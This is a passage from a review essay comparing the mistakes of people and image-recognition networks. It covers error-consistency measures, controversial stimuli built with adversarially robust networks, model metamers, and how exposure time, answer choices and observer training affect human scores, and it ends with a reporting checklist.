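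| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Even the two observers with no errors in common agree on 60 images, which is why raw agreement is misleading.

When two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as a rate of copying. If the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images, and is right or wrong independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this. For example, copying on three images out of eight would give a κ of 0.375.

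In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people had labelled 1,280 of these. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, then eight years old, scored slightly higher at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like those of a standard network than those of people. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the mixed pictures or line drawings.

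### What limits κ

κ can be low just because two observers differ in accuracy. Suppose people get 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 95 right. Even if people also fail on all five of the network's errors, the observed agreement is 0.85 and the expected agreement is 0.77, which gives a κ of 0.35. A network could make no mistake that people don't also make and still look quite unlike them. If one observer is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other does.

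Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time. κ then equals the share of copied results, even when the network's accuracy differs from people's. A large difference in accuracy still limits the maximum κ. If people score 50% and a network scores 10%, κ can't exceed 0.2.

The measure is also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the difference between people and networks in the 2021 comparison of 52 networks. That comparison covered many sets of images, so its averages are more precise than a result from any single set. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to it, the gap between people and networks remained clear, but many of the differences between networks did not. Rankings of which network's mistakes are most like a person's are therefore much less reliable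 than the finding that networks in general make different mistakes from people.

### Error consistency on LAION-C

The best networks were more accurate than the average person on the LAION-C distortions. Li and colleagues report κ values from 0 to 0.4 between people and various networks on these images, though a figure caption in their paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

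These values only weakly support that conclusion, though it may be right. Each participant saw different pictures, so every picture had only one human answer, and nobody could calculate κ between two people. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 0.4 is far below the human level or close to it.

The large differences in accuracy also limit κ. On pictures covered with geometric shapes, the best network scored 81.0% and the average person 34.3%. With those accuracies, κ over the whole set can't exceed about 0.22.

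Mixing easy and hard images, by contrast, raises κ. Suppose two observers both score 95% on lightly distorted pictures and 25% on heavily distorted ones, and their errors within each group are unrelated. κ is zero for each group but 0.51 for the two together, because both observers fail more often on the heavily distorted pictures. Li and colleagues seem to have combined all five strengths of distortion, so some of the agreement they measured may only reflect that strong distortions are hard for all observers.

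### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

One way to avoid mixing easy and hard images is to sort the distortions by difficulty first. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues use human accuracy to measure difficulty, because the distortions' own settings, such as a blur of 5 and a contrast of 5%, have no common scale. They reanalysed 14 sets of pictures from the 2021 comparison, with four people for each type and strength of distortion.

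They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The difficulty score is then:

Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

On clean images, the average logit was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 50% would give a logit of 0 and a score of about −7.6. With 16 categories, guessing gives 6.25% accuracy and a score of about −17.

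A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on clean pictures. The second contained mild distortions, which the paper calls near-out-of-distribution, and the third contained severe ones, which it calls far-out-of-distribution. In the fourth, people did no better than guessing. The difficulty of a distortion predicted the pattern of human errors better than its type did. For example, two different distortions of equal difficulty can produce more similar mistakes than a slight blur and a strong blur.

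Xu and colleagues then compared 31 networks with people, using κ and misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the images they both got wrong. Like κ, it is corrected for chance. The two measures can differ. For example, when the contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which pictures were unreadable but not on what they showed. Xu and colleagues calculated each network's final score by averaging the two measures and dividing by the corresponding agreement between people.

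The order of the networks depended on the difficulty:

| Distortion | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language networks and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Vision-language networks such as CLIP, which learn from pictures together with text, were the most consistent group, but no network came close to the level of agreement between people.

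Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on fine texture, which survives mild distortions but not severe ones. Differences in accuracy could also explain part of the reversal. Convolutional networks did very badly on severely blurred pictures, so their κ there had to be low. Vision transformers are often more accurate than people on easy pictures, which limits their κ there. Accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks also rarely chose the same wrong labels as people under severe distortion.

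The groups differ in training data as well as design. The vision-language networks were trained on captioned pictures, and most of the others on ImageNet alone. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. The result is good evidence that a single ranking of networks by human-likeness is misleading, but weaker evidence that a network's design causes the kind of errors it makes.

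The comparison rightly excludes conditions in which people were guessing. In 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, people's accuracy was not significantly above chance. People who are guessing agree no more often than chance predicts, so a low κ between a network and a person gives no information about the network. Dividing by the κ between people makes this worse. If κ happened to be 0.01 between people and 0.02 between a network and people, the network would seem twice as human-like as a person.

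Including unreadable pictures in a simple average also shrinks the gap. Suppose that on readable pictures κ is 0.4 between people and 0.2 between a network and people, and that both values are zero on an equal number of unreadable pictures. Averaging κ over the two sets cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, although the network has not changed.

### Which wrong answers they give

Two observers could fail on the same pictures and still give different wrong answers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines the direction of errors, such as whether an observer mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. It uses the 2018 laboratory data on 12 distortions and 16 categories.

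People mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse in 71% of category pairs, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points. Networks' errors were asymmetric in fewer pairs (54%), but the average difference was larger, at 14 points. Networks' wrong answers were concentrated on a few labels, and the most common wrong label changed with the type of distortion. Three standard networks had more asymmetric errors overall than people, although their accuracy was not significantly different from people's.

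The size of the lopsidedness is better evidence than the number of lopsided pairs. A pair counts as lopsided if the two directions differ at all, so an observer with more recorded answers will tend to have more of them, and the human figures combine several people. When Caglar and colleagues analysed people one at a time, the number of lopsided pairs fell, but the average difference for each person stayed between 2 and 4 points. It was 12 to 15 points for standard networks and for a group of networks trained on distorted pictures.

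Networks that scored well on error consistency, including CLIP, also made more concentrated errors than people did. A network can therefore fail on roughly the same pictures as people but give different wrong answers.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

A fixed set of distortions may miss the pictures on which a network and a person differ most. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for such pictures directly. A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give different answers. If a person must choose between those answers, at most one model can correctly predict the person's choice.

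Reznik, Golan and colleagues worked with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and changed pixels directly. They report that when a robust network and a standard one disagreed about a picture, people tended to side with the robust one. When both networks were robust, the pictures were often unrecognisable. The networks' confidence about these pictures is a failure, but such pictures are not a good test of where people and networks draw the line between two objects.

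In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues solved this problem with an image generator called BigGAN, which produces pictures with recognisable forms. They chose four ImageNet networks with adversarial training at 4/255, two of them convolutional and two transformers. For each pair of networks, they assigned one label to the first network and a different label to the second, then searched for a picture that minimised:

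loss = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the first network's probability for label A, and p₂(B) is the second network's probability for label B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is about 0.2. If one is 0.99 and the other is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so the search has to find an image that makes both probabilities high.

The search used no gradients and ran for up to 500 rounds. In each round, it tried 22 settings of the generator and moved towards the ones with the lowest loss. There were eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, which gave 56 ordered pairs of labels. Three pictures for each pair of labels with each of six pairs of networks gave 1,008 pictures.

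Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, so every picture had ten answers. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Reznik and colleagues also estimated a human noise ceiling, which is how well other people's answers predict one person's. They predicted each answer from the majority answer of the nine other people who judged the same picture.

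| Predictor of a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 67.3% on average (60.7% to 73.2%) |
| Another individual | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of nine other people, on the targeted pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |

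The two targeted networks always disagree, so the four scores in the first row must add up to 200%. A single network can still score well above 50%, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. They replaced the real answers with simulated ones drawn from one network's probabilities, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement between real people. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures made to target it, depending on which of the four networks they used, so the other three would have had to average about 38%.

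The design could therefore have shown that one of the four networks closely matched people, but none did. It couldn't show how far the four networks as a group were from people, because four networks equally close to people would also score 50% each.

The same would happen to people. If someone could build pictures on which two particular people confidently disagreed, each of them would match a third person about half the time, unless one was more typical than the other. Nobody has done this for object photographs, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they targeted only networks. If individual brains have their own weaknesses, as Kriegeskorte suggested, their experiment would not have found them.

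The targeted pictures show that robust networks make errors that are obvious to people. For some pictures, all ten people who judged them gave the same label, and on each of these, one of the two robust networks gave the other label. When a person was certain of an answer, the majority of the other people agreed with it about 93% of the time.

The 17 untargeted networks scored 17.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and individual people scored 31.3 points above it. By that measure, the networks predicted a person's answers a little over half as well as another person's answers did. The difference of 14.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. Even the best network was 8 points below the human average.

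This comparison is still not quite neutral, because the pictures were chosen to make networks of the same general kind disagree. Pairs of networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. Pictures chosen to make people disagree would lower the human figure instead.

Agreement did not correlate significantly with clean accuracy, network size or robust accuracy, although robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues didn't test any standard networks, so the results don't show whether agreement changes when a network goes from no robustness to some.

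### What robust networks share with human vision

In other experiments, which compare robust networks with standard ones, the robust networks are usually closer to people. Golan and colleagues found this with one standard and one robust network, as did Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same response in a chosen layer of a network as a real photograph does. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same object. According to later papers that summarise a study of metamers, people couldn't recognise those made from the last layers of standard networks, but found those from robust networks much easier. Other networks also did poorly on the metamers that people couldn't recognise.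 Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network, rather than a general difference between networks and people.

Metamers stay close to the original photograph in the chosen layer. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from a starting picture but still strongly activated the network's unit for a category, such as "cup".

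The difference was measured in the pixels, in a middle layer of a ResNet50 and in a deep layer. Increasing the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Increasing it in the middle layer changed texture and colour, and increasing it in the deep layer changed properties such as the object's pose. Twenty-five people then sorted the resulting images into 12 categories.

People recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the standard network's at all three points. This advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper layers, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Adversarial training seems to have made the network's tolerance more like people's for simple changes, such as brightness, than for complex ones.

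There are two reasons to be cautious about that pattern. First, the search didn't hold the network's response perfectly constant. The response fell by 34% on average in the team's main test of the method, so the pictures were not strictly equivalent to the network. Second, the pattern may depend on the type of adversarial training. The robust network had been trained against ℓ2 changes. When Tausani and colleagues used one trained against ℓ∞ changes, other robust networks recognised its deep-layer pictures at least as well as its pixel-level ones. No people took that version of the test, although Reznik and colleagues' networks had ℓ∞ training.

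### How both findings can be true

Two observers can respond to the same features and still put the boundary between categories in different places. For example, in a row of pictures that changes gradually from a dog at 0 to a cat at 10, people might switch from "dog" to "cat" at 5, while one robust network switches at 3 and another at 7.

An attack that moves a picture from position 1 to position 9 in the row will change the answers of both networks and of people, which is why images made with robust networks can steer people. But the two networks disagree about every picture between 3 and 7. People agree with the second network from 3 to 5 and with the first from 5 to 7, so each network matches people on half of these pictures. A standard network also responds to faint patterns that the row does not represent. When such a pattern makes it disagree with a robust network, people will usually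 agree with the robust one.

A single row can't explain why people and networks were both confident about many of the disputed pictures. Real pictures vary in many features, and observers can give those features different weights. People use both ears and fur to tell cats from dogs. If a picture combined a cat's ears with a dog's fur, a person who relied mainly on ears would confidently choose "cat", and a network that relied mainly on fur would confidently choose "dog".

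Adversarial training does little to correct such differences. It trains a network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of each training photograph, but the pictures Reznik and colleagues generated can fall outside that distance. A network can meet the benchmark's requirement perfectly and still classify other images in a way that no person would.

Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what pictures of each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. In the 2020 study, such classifiers predicted people's answers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 better than ordinary classifiers did. Nobody has yet tested this on pictures like the 1,008.

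A simpler test would be to run standard networks on those pictures, since the images and the human answers are public. If standard networks matched people much less than 67.3% of the time, adversarial training would have brought networks closer to people even on images very unlike ordinary photographs. If they matched people about as often, the benefit of adversarial training might not extend to such images, although the comparison would slightly favour standard networks because the pictures were built to make robust networks disagree.

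## How viewing conditions and answer choices change the human score

Reznik and colleagues let people study each picture for as long as they liked and choose between two labels, while Shen and colleagues gave people a fifth of a second and 16 labels. The same person could score very differently on the same pictures under the two designs, so part of any gap between people and networks may come from how the experimenters ran the test.

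### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a person or system knows, and performance is what they do when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer when an object in a puppet show floats in mid-air, which suggests that they expect objects to fall but lack control of their hands.

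In a vision experiment, a person may fail because their eyes can't resolve the detail, because the picture vanished too soon, or because no button matched the answer they wanted to give. None of these failures means the person can't recognise the object. Networks also have constraints, such as having to pick one label from a fixed list.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Limit machines like people.** Put a model of the eye in front of the network, as Elsayed and colleagues did.
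- **Limit people like machines.** Make people choose from the network's labels, as Zhou and Firestone did, or show them each picture only briefly.
- **Align the tasks.** Identical tests can be unfair, so give each side a version that suits it. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and children stickers.

Firestone attributes the attacks' success on people to the model of the eye, but Elsayed and colleagues did not test that model's effect on people separately.

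The right constraint also depends on the question. Showing people a picture for a fraction of a second helps test whether a network resembles the early stages of human vision, but it is much less useful for judging whether a driver would misread a road sign that stays in view for several seconds.

### Five checks and a case study

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, give researchers a checklist:

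1. Isolate the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the test conditions as similar as possible, and state any differences that remain.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism is necessary for a task just because it is sufficient.
4. Test whether the finding holds for other images and tasks.
5. Resist human bias, such as assuming that a network which solves a task must solve it the way people do.

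One of their case studies concerns the second check. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and shrank photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who named it correctly fell by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest crop that people could recognise and a slightly reduced version. The accuracy of computer vision systems fell by only 14 points on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features the systems lack.

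But they had picked those crops at the point where people fail, and a network need not fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's output to choose the crops, and the network's probability for the correct label fell by 0.99. Another team had found that people show only a small drop on crops chosen with a network. People and networks therefore each look fragile on images selected for their own weak points, much as a direct attack does more damage than a transferred one.

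The two large drops are not directly comparable. The drop of 0.71 is an average over many people, who may stop recognizing the object at different points, while the drop of 0.99 is the change in a single network's confidence. The experiment shows that networks can also have a sharp drop, but not that their drop is sharper than people's.

In another case study, Funke and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn to judge whether two shapes are the same. Firestone cites this task as a difference between people and networks that survives a fair test, because the networks in his example could not learn it from a million examples, while people needed about six. Funke and colleagues used a larger network, already trained on photographs, and it learned the task well from 28,000 examples. It still struggled with 1,000, so people may learn such tasks more efficiently. But people come to the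 test with a lifetime of visual experience, so the number of examples is a poor basis for comparison.

### Exposure time

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much a time limit lowers people's accuracy. They used 3D models to make images of 51 kinds of object without backgrounds, showing each object both upright and at unusual angles. Twenty-four people chose between two labels for each picture. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed by a half-second mask of flickering coloured squares. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

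The researchers gave the same choices to five vision networks and seven vision-language models. The table includes three of those models.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
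| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

On unusual poses, people outscored the five networks by 32 points with no time limit, by 21 points at 150 milliseconds and by less than 3 points at 40 milliseconds. GPT-4o scored higher than people who had 40 milliseconds but lower than people who had 150. Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to people with unlimited time. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

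Lucky guesses make the effect of time limits look smaller than it is. Assuming people guessed only when they didn't recognise an object, they recognised about 98% of the unusual poses with no time limit, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds.

Limiting exposure to 150 milliseconds lowered people's scores by about ten points on objects in unusual poses but did not lower them on upright objects. An exposure time that seems long enough in tests with ordinary photographs could therefore still handicap people on difficult ones. Ollikka and colleagues make this point about the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, in which the networks had caught up with people whose viewing time was limited.

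People need far longer to recognize some pictures. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that recognition of tiny crops, like those in Ullman and colleagues' experiment, can keep improving for seconds, while people reach the same level on full pictures in 50 milliseconds. The 2.5-second limit that Li and colleagues set for LAION-C may therefore have lowered people's scores on pictures that left only fragments of the object visible.

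In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, the untimed test differed from the timed versions in more than viewing time. The untimed test showed the two labels alongside the picture, so people could check for features of each, while the timed versions showed the labels only after the picture had gone. People had also seen every picture once before they took the untimed test. Neither difference applies to the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds, where the gap was still almost 19 points.

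The choice of poses also widened the human lead, though people would have led without it. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using a network called EfficientNet, which had failed on 45 of the 96 unusual poses but fails on only about one random pose in seven. The five networks in the comparison scored 54.2% on the poses EfficientNet got wrong and 80.0% on those it got right. But people with unlimited time were nearly perfect even on the poses EfficientNet got right, where the best of the five networks scored 82%.

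Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to gather more evidence or to pass signals back to earlier visual areas, a process that a mask can disrupt. The five vision networks do a fixed amount of computation, so longer exposure would not help them.

Showing people the images for less time lowered their accuracy to the networks' level, but people and networks still had trouble with different images. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds. The networks recognised a jellyfish with the outline of a lampshade, but people had trouble with it at that speed.

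People sometimes outperform networks even when they see an image only briefly. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people who saw distorted pictures for 100 milliseconds still beat the networks of the time, though the objects were easy ones.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a strict test for whether adversarial images exist for people. A small change would have to make a person see almost any picture, such as one of bananas, as any class the attacker chose, such as a crocodile. Hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions don't meet that standard, so neither do errors on hard, briefly shown pictures.

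### Screens and viewing distance

Ollikka and colleagues' participants sat 54 cm from the screen, and each picture covered 13.3 degrees of their field of view, so it was about 12.6 cm across. At twice that distance, every detail would be half as large on the retina. This lowers a person's score when they need fine detail to recognise the object, but it can raise their score when the attack consists of fine detail, because the eye can no longer make out the attack.

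Online experimenters have little control over viewing conditions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise them to ask participants about their equipment and to set minimum requirements, particularly for small or blurry pictures. Zhou and Firestone note that slightly rescaling an adversarial image is often enough to restore the network's original answer. A participant whose browser resizes the image may therefore see a version that would no longer fool the network.

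### Robustness or a filter

A network receives the exact pixel values in the file, while a person sees the image only after it has passed through a screen and the eye. Firestone argues that if a faint pattern is lost along the way, we can't tell from the person's correct answer how their mind would have processed the pattern. He writes that people might recognize some of these patterns if they could see them.

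An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of each colour, so an adversarial change smaller than one level can disappear when the computer rounds the values, and never reach the eye. Rounding can't explain why people resist attacks at the usual benchmark limits, which allow changes of 4 or 8 levels.

The limits of the eye are a more serious explanation for human robustness, since people almost always missed changes of 1/255 in Redgrave and Czajka's test. But other results suggest that these limits don't fully explain it. People could see the changes in Elsayed and colleagues' pictures but made only a few more errors than usual, though the attack was transferred from neural networks. Veerabadran and colleagues found that even changes of 2/255 swayed people's choices very slightly, so the eye must detect some of the pattern.

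Experimenters could test whether the eye's blur protects people from adversarial attacks by showing them the same attacked pictures from several distances. If people made more errors on these pictures as they moved closer, while their scores on clean pictures stayed the same, blur would have been protecting them. If their errors did not increase even when they could make out every pixel, the protection would have to come from something else, such as low sensitivity to contrast or the way the brain recognises objects.

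For security, it may not matter which part of a moderator's visual system removes the pattern, as long as the moderator correctly reads an altered picture that fools an automatic system. But this filtering protects people only from the patterns it blocks. An attacker can switch to coarser changes, as Gaziv and colleagues did using robust networks, and zooming in can let more of the pattern through.

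The reason people resist attacks that fool networks matters for theories of vision. If a network with a human-like eye resisted the same attacks as people, the original difference would lie in the input, and the network might still be a good model of how people recognise objects. If it still failed where people succeeded, the difference would lie in how the input is processed. Accuracy on attacked pictures can support a claim about people looking at a particular screen, but a claim about how the brain recognises objects requires evidence that the eye transmitted the adversarial pattern to the brain.

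### The number and wording of answers

People score higher when the list of answers is short, because more of their guesses are right. Someone who recognises 60% of the pictures and guesses the rest will score 80% with two labels but only 62.5% with 16. A network that makes systematic errors benefits less, because it may confidently choose the wrong label. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models in Ollikka and colleagues' test, scored 45.8% on unusual poses, slightly below chance.

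The human score also depends on which wrong answers people can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agree with a network much less when the alternatives also fit the picture. Ollikka and colleagues took their wrong labels from EfficientNet's predictions, which tends to make the choice harder for similar networks.

Confusing labels lower the human score. With no time limit, people scored 98.0% on upright objects, below the networks' 99.6%. People made only about four errors in roughly 200 answers, and Ollikka and colleagues attribute these to pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a label. Taken alone, this result could suggest that networks recognise ordinary objects better than people do.

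Letting people answer in their own words removes most lucky guesses and any hints from the answer choices. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can combine local cues into a whole, gave people and three models the same 60 questions in this form and scored them by the same rules. Two people averaged 66.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and the other two models scored 28.3% and 30.0%. Two people is a very small sample, but all seven participants in the wider 120-question test did about as well. The result still depended on the task, and in one of the 12 groups of questions, the best model scored 88% while the average person scored 71%.

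### Familiarity with the categories

Labelling ImageNet photographs requires distinctions that most people never learn, including those between 118 breeds of dog. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, therefore trained five people before testing them. The five practised on up to 3,000 photographs, with immediate feedback on the hardest groups of animals, and had a 400-page guide to the labels. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer collection made by closely following the original method. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label the reviewers had accepted for that photograph, since about a fifth of the photographs have more than one valid label.

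| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |

Even after training, people made most of their mistakes on animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both collections, while the best network scored 95% and 89%. An experimenter can therefore raise the human score by using broad, everyday categories and lower it by adding dog breeds.

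*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two newer networks beat the best of these five people across all ImageNet classes, although that person still scored slightly higher on objects.

All five labellers belonged to the research team. Cowley and colleagues advise against this, because team members bring their own ideas about how to do the task. Three had also reviewed the test pictures before, but then avoided them for six months. Memory is unlikely to explain the human scores, since the most accurate person on ImageNet, person E, had never seen the pictures.

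### Lapses of attention

People get tired, lose concentration and press the wrong button, all of which lower their scores. These lapses matter most when people are nearly perfect. In a task with two answer choices, someone who recognises every object but answers at random on 4% of trials will score 98%, which is lower than a network that scores 99%.

Cowley and colleagues recommend very easy check questions, like those Gaziv and colleagues used. Excluding people who fail them gives a better estimate of what an attentive person can do. If researchers instead excluded people who did badly on the hard pictures, they would inflate the human score by also removing attentive people who find the task difficult.

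### Best, average and pooled observers

In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, whether the human or the network wins on ImageNet depends on which person is compared. The best of the five people scored 1.8 points above the best network, and the worst scored 3.6 points below it. The five averaged 95.2%, just below the network's 95.5%. Each score has a margin of error of one to two points, so even the ranking of some individuals is uncertain. On ImageNetV2, all five people beat the network, so the human lead there depends much less on who is chosen.

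Combining people's answers raises the human score further. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two people who could give up to five labels per picture had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. The paper also reports results for an "optimistic" annotator, who counted as right if either person was right. On 204 pictures, this combined annotator had an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for the network GoogLeNet. The difference is about five pictures, and the two people together had two attempts at each picture. A fair comparison would have combined two networks in the same way.

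The best person's score can show that a picture is readable at all, but the average better indicates what most people would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Comparing an ordinary network with the best of several trained people, under ideal conditions, can inflate the human standard in this way.

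### What a study must report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also asks researchers to justify any human summary score that is neither an average nor the measure they used for the model. Studies of adversarial images need some further details. Before readers can judge a claim that people or networks are more robust, they need to know:

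- which observer the experimenters used to design the attack or select the pictures, and how large a change they allowed
- who decided the correct answer for each altered picture, and how long they had to look at it
- how many people took part, what training they had and whether any belonged to the research team
- how long each picture stayed on the screen, whether a mask followed and how much of the field of view the picture covered
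- what answers people could choose from, where the wrong ones came from and when people saw them
- how people scored on unaltered pictures and attention checks, and the rule for excluding anyone
- how much scores varied between people, and whether the researchers summarised people and networks in the same way
- which networks the researchers tested, and whether those networks had trained on similar pictures
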